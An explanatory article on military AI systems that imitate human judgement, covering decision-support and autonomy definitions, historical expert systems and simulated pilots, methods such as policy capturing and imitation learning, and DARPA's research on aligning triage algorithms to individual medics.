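# Military AI that replicates human decision-making: its uses in conflict, crisis and information overload, and the risks of replacing the human

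## What does it mean for a military system to replicate human decision-making?

Armed forces are developing software that makes or recommends decisions that a trained person would otherwise make. These programs rank casualties for treatment, sort intelligence, draft plans and propose targets, and researchers have tested how they might advise leaders in an international crisis. Developers often say these programs model human judgement or decide as an expert would. Those descriptions cover several different achievements, and a program can succeed at one and fail at another.

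A medic may reach two soldiers with comparable wounds, only one of them from the medic's own unit, and have time to treat just one. The medic can't decide on medical grounds but still has to choose. In October 2025, British and American scientists ran simulated mass-casualty exercises in England around choices like this. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news item from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), reports that the exercises examined whether medics favour someone from a similar military background, whether they treat an injured attacker or the victim first, and how much weight they give to the quantity and quality of life.

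Experts disagree about such cases, partly because of stable differences between people. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 scenarios in triage, the sorting of casualties by priority for care. Each scenario has several plausible answers, which the researchers labelled as showing a high or low level of a decision-maker attribute, a measurable tendency that shapes a person's choices where experts disagree. The dataset covers six attributes, including "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who behaved well, and "protocol focus", the tendency to stick to the rules even when that wastes time. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) uses a different set of four. The medic's dilemma falls under one of these, affiliation focus, which is how far someone ranks patients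 by their closeness to his or her own military unit.

A computer could be given the same two casualties. An algorithmic decision-maker is software that chooses among the options in a scenario, whether or not a person then approves the choice. The term comes from the triage programme of DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which planned to compare an "aligned" version, equipped with a person's attributes, with a "baseline" version that lacks them. An alignment score measures how closely the machine's choices match a given person's measured tendencies. Delegation means handing a decision to another person or a machine and accepting its choice. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the goal as algorithms that share the key attributes of humans whom people already trust.

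### Advice, action and the loop

Most military AI used in decision-making leaves the final decision, at least formally, to a person. A decision-support system is software that gives that person analyses, predictions or recommendations. According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, armed forces could use such systems to help decide whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and which strategy to follow. A system may only classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, or it may predict with 85% confidence that the vehicle is a hostile tank and recommend using long-range artillery against it.

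An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish it from a decision-support system by the role that designers give to people. The user of a decision-support system can accept, revise or reject its advice. The distinction does not depend on how sophisticated the software is, since a crude mine-like device can be autonomous and a very capable model can be confined to giving advice.

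Engineers and officers describe the human role in terms of a loop. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each action. With a person on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. With people off the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. These categories do not exactly match the Pentagon's, which treat a weapon with a person on the loop as autonomous. The US directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A White House memorandum of 2026 ordered a review of the directive.

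A system can move between these roles while its software stays the same. The Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that Anduril marketed it with an operator on the loop, but that the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. The article attributes this restraint to both system design and operating procedure, so lifting it might require changing a setting as well as an order, but the part of the machine that finds and follows a target would not need to change.

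Doctrine can also shift the role. In targeting principles revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The principles describe current practice as human in the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but US policy contains no such requirement, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

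The human's role can also shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Holland Michel's study for the ICRC describes systems that merge several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into a single output. The user's only remaining task is to approve or refuse it. The user is still formally in the loop but may have no way to tell which of the merged steps went wrong.

### Three meanings of "replicate"

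Suppose a developer claims that a program replicates the medic. The claim might be about process, meaning that the program follows the medic's steps, noticing the same signs and weighing them in the same order. It might be about choice, meaning that the program picks whichever of the two casualties this particular medic would have picked, however it gets there. Or it might be about the task, meaning that the program sorts casualties well enough to do the medic's job, by any method, without resembling any particular medic.

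Most of the triage research concerns choice. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) compares people's decisions with those of two very different kinds of machine. One was a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and answers written prompts. The other retrieved earlier triage decisions from a library and adapted them to the new patient. A typical test question presented two casualties and five possible responses. The researchers used a person's answers to a series of these questions to estimate how strongly and how consistently the person leaned one way, then compared that pattern with the machine's. Cohn and colleagues write of bringing AI into line with "human reasoning patterns", but their comparison doesn't test reasoning, because it doesn't depend on how either machine reached its answers. It is also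 a loose test of choice, because a machine could share a medic's overall leaning and still pick the other casualty in a given case.

The method of Hu and colleagues shows the gap between choice and process even more clearly. They had a model answer each scenario ten times, five times with instructions to show a high level of an attribute and five times a low level, and then took a weighted vote. A choice scored one if it carried the target label and zero otherwise. Their best performer, a version of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, chose the labelled answer more than 80% of the time. The written explanation reads like a medic's reasoning, but the decision came from the vote, and the explanation came from a single run picked at random from those that had reached the winning choice. The scenario's author had also assigned the target label, so a high score shows that the model can imitate a type of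 decision-maker. A separate test is needed to show whether it can imitate a particular living medic.

A system can also copy a person's decisions accurately and still do the task badly. *ALIGN* (2025) includes a demonstration in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him both need treatment. The baseline model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. The model instructed to value moral desert treats the other patient first, citing greater "moral merit". If triage means treating the worst injury first, only the baseline model does it correctly, but the instructed model is the better copy of a medic who thinks desert matters. This is one illustrative case, with no count of how often it happens, but the same reasoning applies to more ordinary failings, so a faithful copy of a medic who favours his own unit will favour it too.

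How a system reaches its decisions matters even when it does the job, because a program that works differently from a person also makes different mistakes. Image-recognition software identifies a missile by how closely sensor data match the examples labelled "missile" in its training data. Amoroso and colleagues note that researchers who deliberately probe such systems have found errors that a person would easily avoid. A commander therefore can't infer from good average accuracy which individual cases the machine will get wrong, and a person's sense of which cases are hard may be little help.

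### How commanders decide

Any claim to have copied a commander's process depends on what that process is, and there are at least three influential accounts of it.

The best-known model of military decision-making is the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. A commander takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses and acts, and the results feed the next round. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that Boyd considered orientation the most important step. Orientation is the picture of the world that a person builds from heredity, culture, past experience and unfolding events, and it affects both what the commander notices and what he or she does about it. The paper says Boyd is misread in the popular version of the loop, where the faster side wins and automation therefore looks like an obvious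 advantage. On this reading, software that speeds up observation leaves the central step unchanged.

Critics say Boyd's loop is too simple and puts too much emphasis on speed, and they doubt that it is much use outside air combat, for instance in an insurgency or a nuclear stand-off. His defenders reply that he meant it as an analogy, not a tested theory. That defence is reasonable, but an analogy can't establish that machines are unable to orient. The article's case for keeping humans in charge is also theoretical, and it dates from July 2022, before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use.

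When there are hours or days to prepare, a commander instead uses formal staff planning, in which a staff of specialists follows a written procedure. In the US Army's version, the staff receives the mission, analyses it, and develops several courses of action, which are possible plans stating who does what, where, when and why. It wargames each one against the likely enemy response and compares the results. The commander then approves one, and the staff turns it into orders. Because the procedure has named steps with written products, programmers have something definite to imitate.

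Experienced people under pressure often decide what to do by recognising a familiar kind of situation. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they seldom reported weighing one option against another. Once they recognised the kind of situation they faced, they knew what to watch for, what to expect next and what to do. They then imagined carrying out that action. If it seemed workable they went ahead, and if it didn't they modified it or turned to the next one that came to mind. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making, and researchers have since applied the idea to military command. The evidence relies heavily on people's recollections. The method also depends on the decision-maker's experience, so an expert can confidently misread a new situation.

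If Klein is right, a program that generates several plans and ranks them replicates the procedure in the staff manual, not the way experienced commanders decide. The triage tests have a similar limit. Cohn and colleagues divide a decision into being aware of the situation, forming a plan and carrying it out, and they designed their scenarios around forming the plan. The medic in the test is told about the casualties and given a list of options. In the field, much of the skill may lie in noticing that there are two casualties and working out the options.

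### Conflict, crisis and information overload

Decision-makers also need different things from a machine in different settings. Armed conflict requires many decisions, and the enemy tries to deceive whoever makes them. Some estimates collected by Holland Michel for the ICRC suggest that software could cut a search for targets from hours to minutes, and shorter tasks from minutes to seconds. But a commander must also judge whether an attack is lawful, and the US Army has recognised deliberate slowness, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The pressure to hurry can come from the commander's own side. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports, based on anonymous sources, that Israeli officers felt pushed to approve targets in Gaza as fast as software produced them.

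A crisis, in which states are close to war or to a much larger war, involves fewer decisions, but the consequences of a mistake are far worse. The extreme case is a warning of nuclear attack, because a missile typically arrives in less than 30 minutes. Amoroso and colleagues argue that a faster alarm may not give leaders more time to think, because somebody must still check whether it is genuine, and checking could use up whatever time the machine saved. They do not measure this effect. Leaders in a crisis must also guess at intentions, which are harder for machines to predict. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. A computer can predict with some confidence where a missile will land, but what the enemy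 will do next stays partly uncertain however much data the computer has.

Information overload occurs when more relevant information arrives than people can assess before they must decide. It can happen in a war, in a crisis or during routine intelligence work, and it forces people to judge what to ignore. The US military's Maven software is one attempt to relieve it. But software that filters information also makes part of the decision, because the commander will never weigh a report that it ranked too low to display.

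In all these settings, the result depends on how much people rely on the machine's output. Automation bias is relying on it more than its accuracy warrants, as when a medic follows the software's choice of which casualty to treat despite visible signs that its assessment of the wounds is wrong. Algorithm aversion is relying on it too little, as when the medic ignores a sound recommendation because it came from a computer.

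## How is human judgement put into a machine?

Programmers can ask an expert how to decide and write the answers as rules, or they can collect the expert's past decisions and have a computer find a pattern in them. A newer method, prompting a language model, relies mostly on text written by people other than the expert. These methods capture different things and fail in different ways.

### Rules written by hand

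An expert system is a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. A programmer interviews a specialist and turns the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". When incoming data match the conditions, the computer carries out the action, such as giving advice or recording a new fact that triggers further rules. A hypothetical rule for a pilot's aid is "if a heat-seeking missile is approaching and flares remain, recommend releasing them". This method needs no record of past decisions, and anyone can read the rule behind a piece of advice.

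DARPA invested heavily in expert systems through its Strategic Computing programme, which cost more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 (Salisbury, 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*). Expectations were high, and the developer of Lotto, a General Electric battle-planning program, claimed that it could consider almost everything that bears on a battle (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Its inputs included fuel, troop numbers and the geology of a lake floor.

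Another project, the Pilot's Associate, was meant to be an electronic crew member. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes a network of cooperating expert systems that would help a pilot manage information and control the aircraft. A later history, Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, lists five systems, which covered mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the situation around it, tactics and communication with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation. The software identified a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission, advised on evasive action and deployed flares, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing.

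The engineers expected faster computers to solve the speed problem, but other faults were harder to fix. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice, and Lockheed had to add a component that inferred what the pilot was trying to do. The software also couldn't recognise some manoeuvres or accurately predict where the aircraft would end up. By about 1991 it was clear that the Pilot's Associate would not reach operational cockpits.

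A naval planning aid from the same programme did better. Its developers installed it at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor, gave it the same data as the real command centre, and revised it as officers tried it out. By 1987 it could cut some tasks from fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes. Good Science Project credits the close contact with users. The task was probably also easier, because fleet planners have hours to work rather than the seconds a pilot has under attack.

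DARPA also wanted a general expert system that it could reuse across applications, but never got one. Salisbury writes that expert systems could handle only tightly defined inputs and were hard to update. One likely reason is that experts don't mention facts that are always true where they work. A rule that depends on an unstated fact fails when the software is used somewhere that fact doesn't hold.

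### Simulated pilots

A cognitive architecture is a software framework that models human thinking in general. Programmers then add the knowledge needed for a particular job. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is one of the best known. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes Soar's structure as inspired by the human mind. Later versions of Soar include separate memories for facts and for past episodes.

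TacAir-Soar was Soar with knowledge of air combat added. Jones and Laird (1997) explain in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* that the program received roughly what a pilot perceives, already converted into symbols, such as a number for the altitude or a list of words for a radio message. More than 4,500 rules tested those symbols. A rule that matched could interpret the situation, set a subgoal or issue a command for a new speed, heading or altitude, and the flight simulator then worked out how to move the controls. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that in a 1997 exercise the program flew every US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 continuous hours.

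Human pilots flew alongside TacAir-Soar the following year. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison's *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* describes a five-day training event in which the software flew over 200 sorties and, on the first two days, shot down more aircraft than the trainees. One pilot who had lost his flight leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance before an exercise controller intervened. This is a single incident, and Nielsen worked for the company that was bringing the software to the Air Force, but the simulated flying was evidently good enough to pass for a human pilot's at a glance.

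In a second event, a human pilot used spoken orders to lead a wingman flown by the TacAir-Soar program. His wording was imprecise, and the wingman moved out of his sight. When he told it to turn to heading 270, it asked him to authenticate the order and stayed on its existing heading. The procedures in force required this check for unknown directives, but a human wingman would probably have recognised the leader's voice and turned.

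Military experts assessed TacAir-Soar by watching its manoeuvres, weapons use and radio calls, without access to its reasoning. Jones and Laird acknowledge that suitable behaviour doesn't show that the underlying processing is like a person's. But they argue that realistic cockpit inputs and the demands of air combat pushed their design towards human reasoning. They were surprised that changes made for efficiency also seemed to make the model more psychologically plausible. This is the designers' own assessment, and a comparison with how pilots reasoned would be stronger evidence.

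### Getting the rules out of experts

TacAir-Soar's developers linked its rules to doctrine, other documents and interviews, so a reviewer could check where each rule came from. Collecting that material was slow. *Knowledge Acquisition in Support of Artificial Intelligence* (Kleiner and Carey, 1996) describes the work behind a simulated army company commander, also built for DARPA. Army manuals set out what a commander must do but not how a commander thinks while deciding, so the team took each task from the Army's training standards and listed the decisions it involved, the factors affecting them, the information needed and the orders that should result.

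These lists left gaps, and programmers kept returning to the military experts with questions, most often about the most complex behaviour, such as how a commander comes up with possible courses of action. The team therefore ran a tutorial in which the programmers developed courses of action themselves. There was some concern that the tutorial didn't reduce the process to flowcharts and decision matrices, but Kleiner and Carey report that the programmers came away with a much better grasp of the process and implemented it with significant success. The manuals also gave no method for working out which tasks a mission required. Highly experienced officers had always done that by judgement. Klein's interviews suggest that experienced commanders mostly recognise familiar situations, in which case they may have no rule to report.

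Researchers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck and looked for ways around it. Kovarik (1993) described software that observed an expert at work and turned its observations into general rules. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported on software agents that experts could teach directly, as they would an apprentice, by solving problems with the agent. Both approaches reduce the need for experts to explain their reasoning to a programmer, but they depend on examples of the experts' decisions.

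### Policy capturing

Policy capturing uses only a person's past judgements and the information that was available for each one. Suppose an officer rates 200 stretches of road for the danger of a hidden bomb. For each stretch, the officer sees the same few cues, such as the amount of traffic, signs of recent digging and the number of days since the last patrol. A linear regression then finds the weight for each cue that makes the weighted sum match the officer's ratings as closely as possible. The result is a formula, fitted without any data on where the bombs were, that predicts how this officer would rate a new road.

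Psychologists use an equation called the lens model to work out how accurate such a judge will be:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

All its terms are correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the true outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the world, the correlation between the outcomes and the best possible weighted sum of the cues.
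- R_s is the predictability of the judge, the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best fits them.
- G compares the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights produce much the same predictions as the best weights would.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge notices something useful that a weighted sum misses, such as a cue that matters only in combination with another.

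Suppose the officer has G = 0.8, R_e = 0.7, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0.1. The first part of the equation is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.45. The second is 0.1 × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.04. The officer's accuracy is therefore about 0.49.

The formula fitted to the officer's ratings always gives the same rating for the same cues. Its accuracy is G × R_e, which here is 0.56, higher than the officer's. The formula avoids the loss caused by R_s being below 1, but it loses whatever the officer gained through C. With these numbers, the officer would be more accurate than the formula only if C rose above about 0.26.

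In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg tested which effect is larger in practice. Using only scores from a personality questionnaire, 29 clinical psychologists had each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula with 11 weights to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of comparisons. When he fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72%.

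The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, and these random errors can only reduce accuracy. Regression averages them out and keeps the judge's typical weights. In Goldberg's data C averaged 0.08, so the psychologists picked up a little that the formulas missed, but not enough to offset their inconsistency. He also cites an experiment designed so that the correct answer depended on combinations of cues. A simple weighted sum fitted to one trained participant's judgements was still more accurate than that participant, by 0.89 to 0.84.

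But the improvement was small. The typical psychologist's accuracy was 0.28 and the typical formula's was 0.31. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, and fitting a formula to that average didn't improve it, since averaging had already removed most of the random error. A simple formula based on past diagnoses reached 0.44. Predicting outcomes directly may therefore work better than copying an expert when the true outcomes are known. Goldberg recommended policy capturing for situations where they are unknown.

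Policy capturing can't correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently. If the officer always treats heavy traffic as a sign of danger when it is a sign of safety, the regression reproduces that error. The mistake lowers G, which makes both the officer and the formula less accurate. If G fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the formula's accuracy would drop from 0.56 to 0.35. Combining many officers' judgements cancels out their individual quirks, but not a mistaken belief they all learned in the same training course.

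A formula can also predict better than an expert without capturing much of what is distinctive about that expert's judgement. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes found that even formulas that weight every cue equally predicted numerical outcomes better than intuition did. Some of the advantage evidently comes from adding up sensible cues consistently, but someone who knows the subject still has to choose the right cues.

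### Reusing past cases

Case-based reasoning keeps a person's past decisions instead of reducing them to a handful of weights, as policy capturing does with hundreds of decisions. Developers store past situations along with what a person did in each, and define a measure of how similar two situations are. Given a new situation, the computer finds the most similar stored case and adapts the person's decision to fit. For a wounded soldier, it might retrieve the case of an earlier patient with the same injury and a similar pulse, recommend the same treatment and adjust the dose for body weight.

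The method grew partly out of expert systems. One specialist quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The next 'new frontier' of artificial intelligence* saw these dividing into rule-based and case-based types. One of the machines in the triage study by Cohn and colleagues used the method. DARPA's In the Moment programme also funded the work by Molineaux, Weber and colleagues in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*. Scientists from Soar Technology, which had taken TacAir-Soar to the Air Force, helped create the data for their experiments.

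A stored case can preserve an exception that a weighted sum would average out, and a user can look at the precedent behind a recommendation. But the recommendation depends heavily on how the program measures similarity. If the measure ignores whether a helicopter can reach the casualty, the program may match a patient who is an hour from surgery with one who was ten minutes away. Unless the developers set a limit, the program will also return the closest case even when it is nothing like the current situation.

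### Learning from demonstrations

Flying an aircraft or driving a convoy involves a long series of linked decisions, and an expert may find it easier to demonstrate them than to describe them. In the simplest form of learning from demonstrations, called behavioural cloning, developers record what the expert perceived and did at each moment. They then train a program, usually a neural network, to predict the expert's action from the situation. In use, the program outputs the action it predicts for the current situation.

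A program that copies an expert's actions can build up errors. If it steers slightly wide, it reaches a position the expert was never in, so it has no example to follow and is likely to make a larger error next. Skilled demonstrators make this worse because they rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations include few examples of recovery. Developers can ask the expert to correct the program's mistakes as they happen, but that takes more of the expert's time.

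Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the goal behind the behaviour. Suppose a convoy driver can take a 25-minute route across two exposed bridges or a 40-minute route with none, and takes the longer one. If the driver cares only about time and bridges, each bridge must count for more than 7.5 extra minutes, because avoiding two of them was worth a 15-minute delay. Observing more choices would narrow the estimate. The computer can then plan a route through a town where the driver has never been, which a program that had only memorised the driver's turns couldn't do. It looks for the route with the lowest total when the extra minutes for each bridge are added to the travel time.

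The driver may have made the same choice for another reason, such as a false report that the short route was blocked or a wish to pass a fuel depot. The computer would then give bridges a heavy penalty that the driver never intended, and apply it everywhere. A goal that values all routes equally is also consistent with any choice. Developers therefore have to assume which goals are plausible and how often experts make mistakes, and the inferred goal is only as sound as those assumptions.

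### Prompting a language model

With a large language model, a developer may need no data from the expert. The developer describes the person or role, perhaps adds an interview or some past decisions, and then describes the situation. The model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time, calculating which fragment is likely to come next. The answer contains a decision, often with fluent reasons. If the description is only "experienced army medic", the answer reflects how people write about army medics, which may not be how any particular medic decides.

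More information about a person can help a model predict their answers. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and asked it to answer a general social survey as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. So if someone repeated 80% of their own answers, a model performing at that level would match 68% of their answers, not 85%.

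Peng and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They built a model of each participant from extensive earlier data and compared the models with the real people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the model's averaged only about 0.2, and the models' answers varied less than the people's did. The two findings are compatible because a model can agree with most people by giving the most common answer, but its answers correlate with theirs only if it captures how people differ. A model would need to capture those differences to replicate a particular commander.

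Both studies tested civilians, mostly on questions with nothing at stake, and used models that newer ones have since overtaken. The triage work by Hu and colleagues is closer to military use, but it did not try to match a particular medic's decisions. Language models may also help with the older methods. The Soar project's publication list includes a 2024 comparison of language models as aids for building Soar models.

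### Limits that the methods share

All these methods treat what people did, or said they would do, as the answer to reproduce. Those choices may have been wrong, and in war there is often no way to find out. A commander who orders a strike never learns what would have happened if he had waited. Developers could remove decisions that turned out badly, but this would discard some sound decisions and keep some reckless ones that happened to succeed.

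Rare situations provide few human decisions for a machine to learn from. In the group of 200 patients whom Goldberg's psychologists judged most accurately, every formula beat the psychologist it imitated when he fitted it to all the cases. When he fitted the formulas to 33 cases and tested them on the rest, they beat the psychologists in only 62% of comparisons. There are far fewer than 33 real decisions about how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. Exercises can supply more, but they show how people choose when they know that nobody will die. Programmers can write rules for events that have never happened, but they have no experience to test those rules against.

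A machine can also match a person's decisions while relying on different cues. Suppose the enemy always moved its tanks at night before attacking, and an intelligence officer learned to raise the alarm because the movement was at night. A program trained on the officer's decisions might respond only to the tanks. The two would agree on every case in the record, and nobody could tell them apart until tanks moved by day and only the program raised the alarm.

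## Can an AI decide as a particular medic would, and will people delegate to it?

Since 2023, researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme have been building software that imitates the judgement of individual military medics and testing whether medics would hand decisions to it. They focus on decisions where experts disagree, so they can't check the software against agreed answers the way engineers can check a self-driving car against the rules of the road.

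According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the programme's planners took their first answer to this problem from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers collect outlines from many radiologists and check whether a computer's outline falls within that spread. If it does, they count the computer as comparable to a human expert. Turek, who managed the programme at the time, wanted to compare triage decisions in the same way. Copying one particular medic is harder, because a choice can fall within the normal range of expert opinion and still be one that this medic would never make. Most of the later experiments concern this harder task.

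Umlauf, Remley and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, expect that a large war against a well-equipped enemy would bring casualty rates not seen since the Second World War and disrupt evacuation. A few medics would then face complex triage decisions repeatedly. McVay and colleagues, who run the programme's evaluation, suggest that software could act as an emergency back-up or let each medic do more.

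### Aims, teams and phases

DARPA split the work between several organisations, listed in its *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithmic decision-makers, and CACI International designs and runs the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy, law and ethics. Most of the evidence on whether the idea works therefore comes from organisations that DARPA pays to develop or evaluate it.

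DARPA has described the human's role in more than one way. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme's stated aim of fielding algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities" in areas such as combat triage. Turek said in 2023 that he expected the research to support both fully automated systems and ones a person could override. By October 2024 Patrick Shafto was managing the programme, and DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) again described algorithms trusted to make decisions independently.

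The original plan had 24 months on triage in small units, followed by 18 months on mass-casualty events. The second phase is broader than planned. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says the phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber security, where a defender has to trade off keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. Someone who finds an intruder on a hospital server may have to choose between shutting the server down and leaving it on for the doctors who need it.

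The cyber work appears to be at an early stage. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes automated defenders operating in simulations but gives no results for them. McVay and colleagues list cyber defence only as a possible future direction, and DARPA's programme page mentions medicine and security but not cyber defence. The page now describes the goal as aligning "super intelligence" with individual humans, although the published experiments used much more modest language models. If DARPA has kept to the planned 18 months, the second phase ends in October 2026.

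### Measuring a medic's preferences

The first step is to find out how a medic tends to choose. McVay and colleagues measured four attributes. Affiliation focus is the tendency to favour one's own unit. Merit focus is how much a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened, so a medic with a high score would treat a victim before the attacker. Personal safety is how much medics prioritise their own safety when triage is dangerous. Search or stay is the tendency to look for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

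Researchers can't observe these tendencies directly, so they write scenarios that force a choice between them. Hu and colleagues had cognitive scientists write theirs, drawing partly on interviews with triage experts. In one, a medic and an inexperienced assistant face six wounded soldiers. The medic can treat three and leave three to the assistant, which gives the first group a high chance of survival and the second a low one. Or the two can treat all six together, which gives everyone a moderate chance. The researchers labelled the first option risk-averse, which is debatable because a cautious person might well prefer to give nobody a low chance. Every later score depends on labels of this kind.

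Cohn and colleagues first compared two ways of turning a person's answers into a profile. An average is simple, but it can give the same number to a medic who always leans slightly towards saving the most lives and to one who swings between extremes. With averages, scores for how well a machine matched its target bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for machines designed to match perfectly. The researchers therefore switched to probability distributions, using a method called kernel density estimation. It places a small hump over each of the person's answers on a scale and adds the humps together, producing a curve that is higher where answers are more common.

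The curve's accuracy depends on how many answers it is based on. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one trial and six per scenario in the next. A smooth curve drawn from six answers can look more precise than it is.

Answers on a screen may also not predict well what someone would do with wounded people on the ground. McVay and colleagues tested this by putting participants in a virtual-reality emergency where they could move and act freely. They report that the earlier answers predicted the order in which participants treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they tagged casualties for urgency. This is valuable evidence that the questions measure something real, but the presentation gives no figures for how strong the predictions were. Participants were also in no danger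 in virtual reality, which matters most for the attribute of personal safety.

### Steering a language model

To make a language model follow a target profile, Hu and colleagues began by giving it a definition of an attribute, describing what a high or low level of it looks like and asking for a choice. Language models give varying answers to the same question, and a model with a strong leaning may fail to follow the instruction. Hu and colleagues deal with both problems through a weighted vote, which they call weighted self-consistency, where answers given under opposite instructions count against each other.

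Suppose the target is a medic with high affiliation focus, and the model leans towards treating the stranger. The figures here are invented.

| | Treat own unit's soldier | Treat the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs told to show high affiliation focus | 2 | 3 |
| Five runs told to show low affiliation focus | 0 | 5 |
| Score (first row minus second) | +2 | −2 |

A simple majority of the first five runs would pick the stranger. The system instead subtracts the results of the runs with the opposite instruction, which removes the model's general leaning and leaves the effect of the instruction. That effect favours the soldier, so the system picks the soldier.

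Hu and colleagues measured success with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at imitating the high level of an attribute and its accuracy at imitating the low level. An unsteered model gives the same answer whichever level is the target, so its two accuracies add up to 100%. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance. For example, accuracies of 80% and 20% have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 32%. In 2024 the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 43.8 without steering, 74.7 with instructions alone and 84.3 with weighted self-consistency. The last improvement came from adding runs with the opposite instruction, since five runs with the correct instruction did no better than one.

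The test was small, with only three scenarios for protocol focus. It was also fairly easy, because the researchers meant the labels to be obvious to a human reader. Every target was an extreme, whereas a real medic may favour his own unit in some cases and not in others. Newer models did not necessarily do better. In 2025, *ALIGN* tested four of them on the same scenarios with instructions but no voting, and their average accuracy ranged from about 66% to 75%, against roughly 50% without steering. A model trained on human values reached 83%, but only 50% on fairness. Current models are several generations ahead of all of these, so the results are better evidence for the method than for what today's systems could achieve.

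*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the Kitware team, introduced comparative regression, in which the language model no longer chooses an option but rates them all. The model is given all the options together, along with five similar examples and their scores, and rates each option from 0 to 1 on each attribute. A simple formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target profile.

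A medic might have a target of 0.2 for merit focus and 0.8 for affiliation focus. If the model rates one option at 0.3 and 0.9, its distance from the target is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If it rates the other at 0.6 and 0.1, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.7²), or about 0.81. The formula picks the first option because it is closer to the target. The ratings don't depend on the target, so developers can store them and reuse them for another medic without running the model again. They can also see which rating led to the choice, although the model's ratings may be wrong.

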